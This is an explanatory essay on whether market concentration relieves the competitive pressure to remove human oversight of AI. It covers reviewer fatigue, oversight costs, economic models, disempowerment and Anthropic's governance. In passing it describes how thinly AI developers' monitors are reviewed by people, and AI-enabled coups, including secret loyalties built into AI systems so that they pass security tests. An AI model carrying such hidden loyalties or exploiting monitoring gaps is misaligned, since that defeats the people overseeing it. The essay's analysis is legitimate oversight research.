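# Does market concentration relieve the competitive pressure to remove human oversight of AI?

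## Human oversight as a competitive cost

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is people's practical ability to review, correct, veto or stop an AI system's decisions and actions. Companies, governments and armies now give AI systems work that employees used to do, from writing software to planning military operations, and most proposals for doing this safely keep a person in the process. That person costs money and takes time, so an organisation that keeps one may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Competitive pressure is the loss of profit, market share, security or, at worst, survival that an organisation suffers for bearing a cost its rivals avoid.

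If competition pushes companies and states to remove human oversight of AI, reducing competition might relieve that pressure. A company with no serious rival could pay human reviewers and wait for them, and so could a state that no other state can threaten. Some critics hold that concentrating control of AI in so few hands would itself cause most people to lose their influence. Others think several competitors under common rules would be safer than a single dominant one.

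### What overseers do

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. European law asks for much the same. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. A person who is merely present does not satisfy the article. (Many of the Act's high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.)

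The strictest form of human oversight in everyday use is approval before action. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. When the agent reaches a step that needs permission, the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly (*Agent-Native Applications*, 2026).

Review of finished work is looser. People usually read only a small sample of the records, picked out by an automated monitor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at the AI developer Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. It estimates that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity at the leading developers.

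Human oversight also includes the power to stop a running system. An agent can keep working at machine speed until someone pauses it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI shut the run down two and a half hours after that.

The word "working" in the definition matters because a reviewer can stay in place after oversight has stopped. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that an approval step provides no oversight if people pass it as a matter of routine. There is decent evidence that this happens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers,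 in which one request per session showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The exact gap deserves some caution, because the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The fatigue is harder to dismiss. It also seems to depend on what people have to judge, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but 3% of its individual requests.

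Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower way that oversight can decay. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. So competitive pressure can weaken human review without anyone abolishing it, by giving each reviewer more to approve and less time to think.

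### What oversight costs

Oversight cost is the money, delay and lost performance that come with keeping human oversight. The money mostly pays for people's attention. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a review of AI-assisted software engineering, counts the effort of inspecting, validating, repairing and integrating AI output, and cites practitioners who find that this sometimes exceeds the effort the AI saved. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

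A system's unaided accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. Two firms that buy apparently equal systems could therefore face quite different supervision costs.

Human oversight causes delays that matter more as AI improves. Pistillo and colleagues explain why using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts dominate the total time. Anthropic reports that sessions with its Claude models are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person.

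Suppose a project takes 80 hours of work and 20 hours of human review. A firm that does the review takes 100 hours, 1.25 times as long as a rival that skips it. If AI does the work ten times faster, the first firm needs 28 hours and its rival needs 8, a ratio of 3.5. At a hundred times faster, the ratio is 26. The same 20 hours of review therefore puts a firm at a greater relative disadvantage as AI speeds up the rest of the work.

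The example assumes that the work waits for the reviewer. Reviewing a sample afterwards doesn't delay the work, so the growing penalty falls mainly on approval before action. Unfortunately, that is also the form of oversight that can prevent an irreversible mistake.

Lost performance is how much more the agent would have achieved with fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted Claude Code's automated check, users of the check submit about 25% more code changes. The company does not describe a controlled comparison, and the people who switched may already have been busier.

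These are gross costs. Oversight also catches errors that a firm might otherwise pay for later. That prospect restrains a firm less when others bear the damage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties and that legal liability for them remains unclear. A firm that drops review can therefore save its whole cost while other people suffer much of the resulting harm.

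### Why competition might remove it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that AI systems across the economy will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Firms would then gain by handing over authority as well as routine tasks. Those that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage to those that cede substantial control, and might be unable to compete.

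Investors also have reason to move their capital towards businesses that rely less on people, because a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which have equivalents for AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process ends in disempowerment, people's lasting loss of influence over the institutions and decisions that shape their lives. They extend the argument to states, which may respond less to their citizens once they no longer need citizens' labour and taxes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, so delegation alone is not disempowerment. The danger is that people permanently lose those ways to make changes.

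Kulveit and colleagues describe two mechanisms: decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will be displaced by those who don't.

One way competition can remove human oversight is through managers' incentives. A manager compares the cost of human reviewers with the losses they prevent, looks at what rivals are doing, and decides to let the reviewers go. The manager could instead keep them on principle, for fear of a lawsuit, or because customers ask for a human signature.

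The other is selection, which can remove oversight even if no manager changes policy. In a market of ten firms, five might keep strict oversight and charge slightly more to cover it. Customers drift to the cheaper five, and eventually the careful firms close or sell themselves to competitors. The share of firms with strict oversight has then fallen from half to none.

Incentive and selection respond to different remedies. Persuading managers that oversight matters weakens their incentive to remove it but does little about selection, because the firms that keep it are the ones that go out of business. Removing a firm's rivals stops selection in that market, since nobody is left to take its customers, but the manager of a monopoly can still want to save the salaries of human overseers.

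If a market became concentrated through competition in which oversight put firms at a disadvantage, the surviving firm is more likely to be one that removed oversight early. That firm might have the money to restore oversight but lack the people who know how to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues base their forecast on how markets generally behave, not on measurements of supervised firms losing to unsupervised ones. The figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect from AI developers fit the forecast. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts, and it led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still make the consequential decisions on whether to proceed. Pistillo and colleagues plausibly name competitive pressure as one driver of the change. But a developer with no rivals would also want its agents to spend less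 time waiting for people, and the figures alone don't show how much each motive contributed.

### Share, lead and security

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or capability. The simplest measure is the market share of the largest firm, or of the largest four together. The Herfindahl index (in full, Herfindahl–Hirschman) uses every firm's share. It squares each share in percentage points and adds up the results:

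HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 10,000, and a hundred equal firms give 100. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share, so the index is higher for a market with one dominant firm than for a market of equal firms, even when both have the same number of firms.

The Lerner index looks at prices instead. It takes the price P and the marginal cost MC, the cost of supplying one more unit, and computes

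L = (P − MC) / P

Under textbook perfect competition, price falls to marginal cost and the Lerner index (L) is zero. A firm that charges 20 for a unit with a marginal cost of 5 has an L of 0.75, which suggests that rivals are not forcing its price down.

A high Lerner index does not prove that an AI developer has slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to survive. Answering one more customer's question costs little, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and rising. A developer can therefore charge four times its marginal cost and still lose money after paying for training.

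Market share is misleading in a different way, because it measures past sales. Competitive pressure depends on how far ahead the front runner is, in time or capability, and whether anyone is likely to close that lead. A developer might have 85% of sales while its nearest competitor is three months from releasing a better model and customers can switch in an afternoon. The market's Herfindahl index would be at least 7,225, indicating high concentration, but the developer's managers would probably still be worried about losing customers.

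Conversely, a firm could hold a long lead that its sales do not reveal, because developers run their most capable agents internally, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They also quote Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could compound into a durable lead once models help to build their successors. If developers believe that, a narrow lead gives them a reason to hurry.

A firm or state is dominant if no present rival can displace it. Its dominance is secure if nobody expects a rival to displace it later, and threatened if one might. Concentration indices cannot show whether a dominant firm is secure or threatened.

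### Developers, users and states

The answer also depends on whether the competitors are countries or companies. Bengio and colleagues attribute 64.5% of 2024's notable AI models to developers in the United States and 24.2% to developers in China. If each country is treated as a single firm, the Herfindahl index is above 4,700, which indicates a very concentrated market. But the American models came from several companies that compete hard with one another.

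Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly about the firms that use AI rather than those that develop it. Even if a single developer supplied every insurer in a country, the insurers would still compete with one another, and an insurer that had people check each claim would still be slower than one that didn't. A monopoly among developers would therefore not change the pressure on insurers to remove human oversight. Developers and the firms that use their models can also have different reasons to spend on safety, so *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the provider separately from the competing firms that build on its model.

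However, one developer's decision can affect many customers at once. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, although users could change the setting back.

States compete for security as well as income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries which rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind those that give AI systems more power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how a military commander might come to see turning down a faster and cheaper AI system as irresponsible. Selection is weaker among states than among firms, since states seldom go out of business, but fear of a rival can create competitive pressure without it. A company with no competitor at home may still feel this pressure through its government, if the government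 worries about a competitor abroad.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether concentration relieves the pressure to remove human oversight combines three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

Whether a dominant actor can maintain human oversight depends on how much slack it has, how secure its lead is, and whether the disadvantage of waiting for people keeps growing as AI gets faster.

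Having no rivals removes one reason for a firm to drop human oversight of AI, but dropping it would still save money. Having no rivals may also remove some reasons to keep oversight, such as the risk of losing customers to a competitor after a scandal.

Oversight can be internal, when the controller's own people supervise its AI, or external, when outsiders such as courts, voters, regulators and rivals supervise the controller. A company whose staff carefully check every important decision its AI makes, and have the authority to stop any of them, could still be accountable to nobody outside the company.

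## The view that a dominant actor can afford oversight

The case for concentration is that a firm or state with no serious rival can pay for human oversight and still survive. It draws on economists who wrote about monopoly long before modern AI, and on later writers who worried that competition destroys costly things people value. Most were not writing about oversight, and some of their arguments apply to it better than others.

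### A worked example

A small model shows why the number of rivals might matter so much. In Cournot competition, named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given. All the output then sells at one price. Suppose that price is

P = 100 − Q

where Q is the total output of all firms. Producing a unit costs 60 with human oversight and 50 without it. One firm keeps oversight and all its rivals drop it.

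If the careful firm is alone and produces x units, it earns (100 − x − 60) × x, which is highest at x = 20. The price is then 80 and the profit is 20 × 20 = 400.

Now suppose there are n firms: the careful one, producing x, and n − 1 rivals, each producing y. If the careful firm sells one more unit, it gains its margin on that unit, P − 60. But the extra unit also lowers the price by 1 on everything it sells, which costs it x. It therefore expands until P − 60 = x. Its rivals do the same with their lower cost, until P − 50 = y. Substituting 100 − x − (n − 1)y for the price gives two equations:

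2x + (n − 1)y = 40

x + ny = 50

The solution is

x = (50 − 10n) / (n + 1), with y = x + 10

Since the careful firm's margin equals its output, its profit is x². Each rival's profit is y².

| Firms in the market | Price | Careful firm's output | Careful firm's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 400 | none |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 65 | 5 | 25 | 225 |
| 4 | 62 | 2 | 4 | 144 |
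| 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With five firms, the price falls to 60, which is the careful firm's unit cost, so that firm has no reason to produce anything. If all five had kept oversight, each would have earned about 44. The careful firm therefore fails because its competitors avoid a cost that it pays, not because of the number of competitors alone.

The example leaves out fixed costs, such as the cost of training a model. If staying in the market cost every firm 50, the careful firm would have to close once it had two rivals, while each rival could cover the 50 easily.

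Cournot competition is also fairly mild. If the firms sold identical products and competed on price, a single rival could take every customer by charging 59. On the other hand, customers who would pay extra for work that a person has checked could keep the careful firm in business in a crowded market.

### What economists thought monopolists do with their slack

The monopolist in the example has 400 left after paying for oversight. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that such profits help firms make long-range investments. In *Creative Destruction*, an extract from a book first published in 1942, Schumpeter (1950) compared investing in a changing economy to shooting at a target that moves jerkily. He argued that firms will not make these investments without some protection. They use patents, secrecy and long contracts, and where these fail they may charge high prices to recover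 their money quickly. Profits from unusually good periods also carry them through unusually bad ones. He thought the main value of being the only seller was protection from market upheaval and "the space it secures for long-range planning", more than the chance to charge a monopoly price.

Human oversight is like a long-range investment in that the firm pays its reviewers now, and the benefit may be an accident avoided years later. A firm protected from competition can wait for that benefit, while a firm that has to match its rivals' prices this quarter can't.

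However, Schumpeter was explaining innovation rather than restraint. He defended restrictions on competition as a way to make the economy go faster, comparing them to the brakes that let cars travel faster. In his account, a modern company sets up a research department as soon as it feels it can afford one. His biographer, the historian Thomas McCraw, writes in *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition* (2012) that Schumpeter judged policies by their effect on innovation and cared little about the size of firms as such. McCraw also advises extreme care in applying Schumpeter's ideas to particular cases. Schumpeter's account therefore supports the claim that a dominant AI developer could afford human oversight, but a developer that behaved as he described might well spend the money on its next model instead.

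In a 1935 survey of the theory of monopoly, the British economist John Hicks suggested instead that monopolists take part of their gain as a quiet life. Profit changes very little near the most profitable output, so working hard to find the exact maximum may not be worth the trouble. In the example above, if the monopolist produces 18 units instead of 20, its output falls by 10% but its profit falls by only 1%, from 400 to 396.

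If Hicks was right, a monopolist might keep its human reviewers because nobody wanted the trouble of reorganising the work without them. That would be a weak safeguard, though, since his argument covers only small departures from the most profitable output, and dropping oversight would raise the monopolist's profit from 400 to 625.

 A manager who wants a quiet life may also find it quieter not to check what the AI is doing.

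Schumpeter largely rejected the idea that dominance frees a firm from competitive pressure. He granted that some monopolies were complacent, but he thought a monopoly position was generally "no cushion to sleep on", because a firm keeps it only by staying alert.

Richard Cyert and James March made slack part of the theory of organisations in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom needs a certain payment to stay. Organisational slack is the resources the firm has left after those payments. It can be wages above the going rate, extra dividends, or departments that grow without anyone checking what they earn. Slack builds up in good years because people's demands rise more slowly than the firm's income, and the firm survives bad years by cutting it.

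A team of human reviewers could easily be one of those departments. It would then compete with everyone else who wants a share of the slack, and the firm may cut it when business gets worse and the slack shrinks.

### Stopping selection from above

While the economists explain how one firm could bear an extra cost, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how a whole civilisation could avoid losing things that take resources to keep. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

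Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressure to lead to desirable outcomes. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that beings that devote everything to surviving and multiplying might displace beings that devote something to what makes life worth living. Independent competitors can't easily prevent this, because any that holds back loses ground to the rest. A singleton could prevent it by deliberately changing the fitness function, the rule that determines which kinds of agent prosper and multiply. It could also stop arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war.

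This is more than having the money to pay for oversight. In the example, a singleton could impose a tax of 10 on every unit that firms produce without human oversight. Unsupervised firms would then have the same unit cost as the careful firm, and all five could survive with oversight in place. A singleton could therefore relieve the pressure on firms that use AI, such as competing insurers, while a monopoly among AI developers would not.

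A company with 90% of the market for AI is not a singleton, since governments can still tax it, regulate it or break it up. A singleton also doesn't have to be a company or a dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a moral code that spreads everywhere because those who follow it benefit. A singleton can also contain many independent agents with different goals. Bostrom's argument favors having someone who can set the terms of competition, and an international agreement with strong enough enforcement might do that without any dominant firm. The argument supports market concentration only if concentration leads to that kind of control.

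Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, made a similar argument in a 2014 essay that uses the name of the god Moloch for destructive competition. He describes competitors who are all trying to get more of one thing, and who then get a chance to do so by giving up something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the others die out, until everyone has made it and nobody is ahead any more. In one of his examples, rats on an island can spend time on art while food is plentiful. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to look for food gradually replaces the artists.

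Alexander thinks four things hold this process back: surplus resources, physical limits, the fact that markets and elections partly reward giving people what they want, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three, which leaves coordination as the main restraint. The essay considers monarchy as one way to coordinate. A monarch who has permanently won every competition no longer has to sacrifice anything to keep up, and can set rules for everybody else.

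Alexander doesn't endorse monarchy, and points out that it would leave everyone dependent on one person's whims. A monarch may also still face competition, since rulers need generals and officials to carry out their orders and have to keep them loyal. Alexander adds that a community that walls itself off still faces foreign armies and foreign economic competition, so the pressure stops only once control extends to all serious competitors.

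Alexander prefers a superintelligent AI that shares human values and suppresses any competition to it. Bostrom likewise lists a friendly superintelligent machine among the possible singletons. In both cases, people might keep much of what they value but lose the power to correct or stop the system that protects it. So even if one supreme authority could save art and friendship from competition, it would not necessarily preserve human oversight.

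*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the 2014 essay, calls it too pessimistic and suggests assuming that people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. This would remove the careful firm's disadvantage in the example if customers were unselfish enough to pay 10 more for supervised work. But if only the firm's managers are unselfish, the firm still goes out of business when the fourth rival arrives.

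### Slack and rare disasters

Alexander (2020) returns to the subject in *Studies On Slack* with a thought experiment about animals that have no eyes. An eye needs three parts that must evolve one after another. Each part makes the animal eat 1% more, and none is useful until all three are present. Under perfectly intense competition, an animal with one part always loses to an animal with none, so eyes never evolve. If competition is weaker, some animals with only some of the parts survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the rest.

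Human oversight seems closer to the essay's example of a magnetic shield than to its example of the eye, an innovation that eventually becomes an advantage. In the shield example, a solar flare occasionally kills every animal without a shield, but shielded animals need 1% more food. Between flares, the unshielded animals outcompete the shielded ones. If needing more food means 1% fewer offspring, the ratio of shielded to unshielded animals after t generations is 0.99ᵗ times its starting value. If the two groups start out equal, there is only about one shielded animal for every hundred unshielded ones after 458 generations. The next flare then kills nearly all the animals.

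The shield would greatly benefit the species as a whole, but an animal that has one loses out to competitors that don't. Alexander argues that such problems need a second layer, a group that can set binding rules for its members and punish those who break them. A government can do this for its citizens and a company for its employees. Similarly, a firm that controlled a whole industry could require human oversight in every part of it.

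Alexander applies the idea to monopolies, which have "limitless slack" and can wait ten or twenty years for research to pay off. Xerox, for example, had a monopoly on photocopiers while its PARC laboratory developed laser printing, Ethernet and the graphical user interface. Bell Labs, owned by the telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor and information theory.

These are famous successes, and monopolies that did nothing interesting with their money get less attention. A monopolist may also get credit for most of the inventions in its field because it employs most of the people who could make them, when several competing firms might have invented more. Alexander recognises that monopolies can stagnate, noting that Xerox was not the first to bring a personal computer to market, and concludes that some balance between slack and competition is probably best. Both laboratories show monopolists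 paying for invention, which supports the view's premise that such firms can afford expensive, slow projects but doesn't show that they would choose caution.

### What has to be true

Dominance relieves the pressure to remove human oversight only if it is secure. Schumpeter, whose work otherwise lends this view some support, doubted that it usually is. He thought that competition from new products and methods "disciplines before it attacks", so that a businessman feels he has competitors even when he is alone in his field. He also thought that long-run monopoly was extremely rare without government support, and that outside public utilities a single seller could generally keep its position for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist. If that is true of AI, most dominant developers will feel threatened and want to use their slack to stay ahead. Their worry would be justified in the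 example, where a single unsupervised entrant cuts the careful firm's profit from 400 to 100.

*Studies On Slack* explains why a few firms might be safer from competitors than Schumpeter supposed. Someone who wants to compete with Boeing has to pay for a giant aircraft factory before selling any aircraft, and most people would run out of money first. The newcomer's lack of slack protects the incumbent. But Alexander observes that investors exist to provide slack, by giving money now in return for a share of later profits. The cost of developing a leading AI model therefore keeps out most would-be rivals, but not those with rich and patient backers.

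A singleton would be far more secure than any firm. Bostrom thinks it might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. People who came to regret creating it would then be unable to remove it.

The slack must also be large enough, and the example allows a rough calculation. If oversight adds k to the unit cost instead of 10, the careful firm produces

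x = (50 − kn) / (n + 1)

and leaves the market once the number of firms reaches 50/k. At a cost of 5 per unit it can survive with up to eight rivals. At 25 it fails as soon as it has one. At 50 even a monopolist earns nothing, because no customer will pay more than the supervised product costs to make.

It isn't clear which way AI will move these numbers. Cheaper production would help the careful firm. If AI reduced the unit cost without oversight from 50 to 10, and oversight still added 10, the firm would last until there were nine firms instead of five. But AI agents may produce so much more work to check that the cost of oversight rises, and customers may care more about speed than price. A monopolist can keep oversight more easily because its customers can't go to a faster supplier, but they can still decide that the service is too slow to be worth buying.

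Finally, the people who control the slack have to want human oversight. Neither Schumpeter nor Cyert and March give a reason to expect this preference, and Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The strongest version of the view is therefore only that secure dominance would let managers who sincerely want people in charge act on that wish, whereas competition can force them out. The wish also has to last. A founder who insists on human review may have enough control to overrule shareholders who consider it wasteful, but a successor with the same control could abolish it.

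## The view that concentrated control is itself disempowerment

A critic of concentration can accept that a secure and well-meaning company would supervise its AI carefully, and still object that the supervisors all work for the company. Everyone else might have no more influence over the AI than if nobody supervised it.

### Four combinations

Internal oversight, by the controller's own people, and external oversight, by outsiders, can each survive without the other, as these invented examples illustrate.

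| | External oversight kept | External oversight lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal oversight kept** | An insurer's staff review its AI's decisions, and customers can appeal to a court | A dictator's officers approve everything an AI police system does, and no court or voter can overrule them |
| **Internal oversight lost** | A bank lets AI decide on loans without any staff review, but a regulator can fine the bank or close it | AI runs a country's taxes, police and courts, and neither officials nor citizens can change what it does |

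A dominant company can use its spare resources to fund internal oversight. Those resources do nothing for external oversight and may well weaken it, because a company rich enough to ignore its competitors can also afford better lawyers than its regulator can.

External overseers also rely on insiders for information. If the bank's regulator asks why the AI refused a loan and nobody at the bank knows, the regulator can punish the bank but will struggle to correct the decision.

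### Why states have needed their people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Some autocrats had this reason too. In South Korea and Taiwan, their investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

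AI could end much of this dependence. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, most of the tax revenue will come from their owners, and the government will lose little by neglecting everyone else's education.

The security forces matter most in an emergency. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that treats people badly enough risks a mutiny. Individual officers can also refuse orders. A government with an automated force would face neither problem. It might also be able to predict a protest and break it up before it grew.

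Kulveit and colleagues also worry about the law. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply it. If AI drafts and interprets legislation, the law could become too complicated for people to use or challenge without an AI's help.

Elections could continue, but a government that needs only votes from its citizens would lose less by taking those votes away. Taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state depended less on them.

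### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about companies as well as states. It starts from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A rentier state gets most of its income from such a resource instead of from taxes on its citizens' work, so it has reason to pay for wells, roads and ports but much less reason to pay for schools.

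The intelligence curse is the same loss of incentive, with AI in place of oil. Drago and Laine expect it to be stronger, partly because oil can run out. An oil state also still needs people to manage the industry and guard the ruler, but AI could eventually do those jobs too.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. If other states start to get similar shares of their revenue from AI companies, the curse is taking hold.

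The history of rentier states is mixed, though. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 over the same period.

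Eibl and Hertog think that rulers want above all to stay in power, and that their policies reflect how threatened they feel. This is a problem for the case for dominance, which requires the dominant actor to be secure, because a ruler with nothing to fear also has little reason to share. The problem is less serious because an actor can be secure against rivals without being secure against the public. A company with no competitors, for example, might still be afraid of its regulator.

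Oman also shows that welfare can improve greatly without any gain in influence. Omanis became much healthier under Sultan Qaboos but did not gain the power to replace him. Drago and Laine's best case for a world of labour-replacing AI has the same weakness. It is a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

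The real Norway is more encouraging, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that already work may therefore survive this kind of wealth. However, Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources and needs its people to work.

AI could make workers unnecessary whether one company supplies it or a hundred do. Competition might make this happen sooner, since Drago and Laine expect it to drive firms that keep their junior employees out of business. Concentration adds a further problem, because fewer people then own the technology and receive the income, and fewer outsiders are strong enough to oppose them.

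### What outsiders lose when rivals disappear

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if Western governments and companies brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. AGI is roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people.

If AI developers merged, fewer outsiders would be able to expose malpractice. Rival developers have engineers who can recognise what another company is doing wrong, and a commercial reason to publicise it. A government inspector may have the authority to investigate but lack the expertise. After a merger, many of the people with that expertise would work for the project they needed to criticise. Customers would also lose the option of switching from an AI system that favours its developer's interests to one that serves them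 better.

Forethought also expects everyone else to have less access to advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. In the numerical example of the careful firm, customers buy twice as much from five firms as from one, at a lower price. If people need future AI to run a business, fight a court case or check a government's claims, those without it will have much less influence than those with it.

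A single project would probably be closer to the government too. The US president can pay more attention to one AI project than to five. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the government would become less independent of the project it is supposed to supervise.

How much a merger concentrates control depends on what would have happened without it. If three separate developers all relied on the same defence ministry, under secrecy rules that kept outsiders away, control might not be much less concentrated than if they had merged.

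### Seizing power with a small group

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider an illegal route to concentrated power. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to move and officials have to obey the new leader, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. If AI systems did those jobs, a very small group might not need anyone else's cooperation.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later obey that person. Insiders could keep exclusive access to an AI that is better than any other at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to build up power until they can take over.

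Forethought points out that having a single project makes secret loyalties and exclusive access easier to maintain. Fewer independent experts could discover secret loyalties, and the project would have no commercial need to sell its best system. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers, which is impossible if there is only one.

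Nobody has yet staged such a coup. The argument assumes AI that can replace soldiers and officials almost completely, and until such AI exists, plotters will still need human help. Having more developers would also put more people in a position to attempt a coup, although each would face rivals with comparable systems.

### Who oversees Anthropic

The filing Anthropic made on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, shows in detail how a company can answer to its own leaders more than to outsiders, though Anthropic is not dominant, since it has strong competitors.

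Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares sold to the public together carry the other 49.9%, however many there are, so the founders can win these votes even if every other shareholder opposes them. If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public's vote. The special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

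The founders do not control the whole board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, elects four of the seven directors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and they choose their own successors. Shortly before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

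The trust also faces a check on one of its four directors, the "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Stock exchange rules usually require an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company", as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

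Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That sounds too strong for a rule about one director, but the split of board seats partly supports it. The founders' share elects three directors and the trust freely chooses three, so the designated director can hold the deciding vote. With the employees' support, the founders could block the trust's choice for that seat and deny the trust a majority. Even an empty seat might help the founders, because loops notes that before the offering, the chief executive, who is also a founder, could break a tied vote.

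The extra votes for Anthropic's founders were new in 2026. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, they were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Such arrangements are common in the industry. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

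The structure could protect human oversight of Anthropic's AI. Shareholders who want faster growth can't vote out directors who pay for human review, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives those directors some protection from lawsuits. But shareholders who thought the company was careless could also do very little about it. The structure weakens only shareholders' oversight, since courts, governments, customers and rivals can still put pressure on Anthropic. Other outsiders may also have a greater interest in caution than investors do.

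Formal powers can matter less than they appear to. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026) that Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors who had fired him left.

The employees had so much influence partly because OpenAI needed them. In a company where AI does most of the work, a threat to resign would matter less. Anthropic's staff would still vote on the designated director, but there might be far fewer of them.

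### Can internal checks replace rivals?

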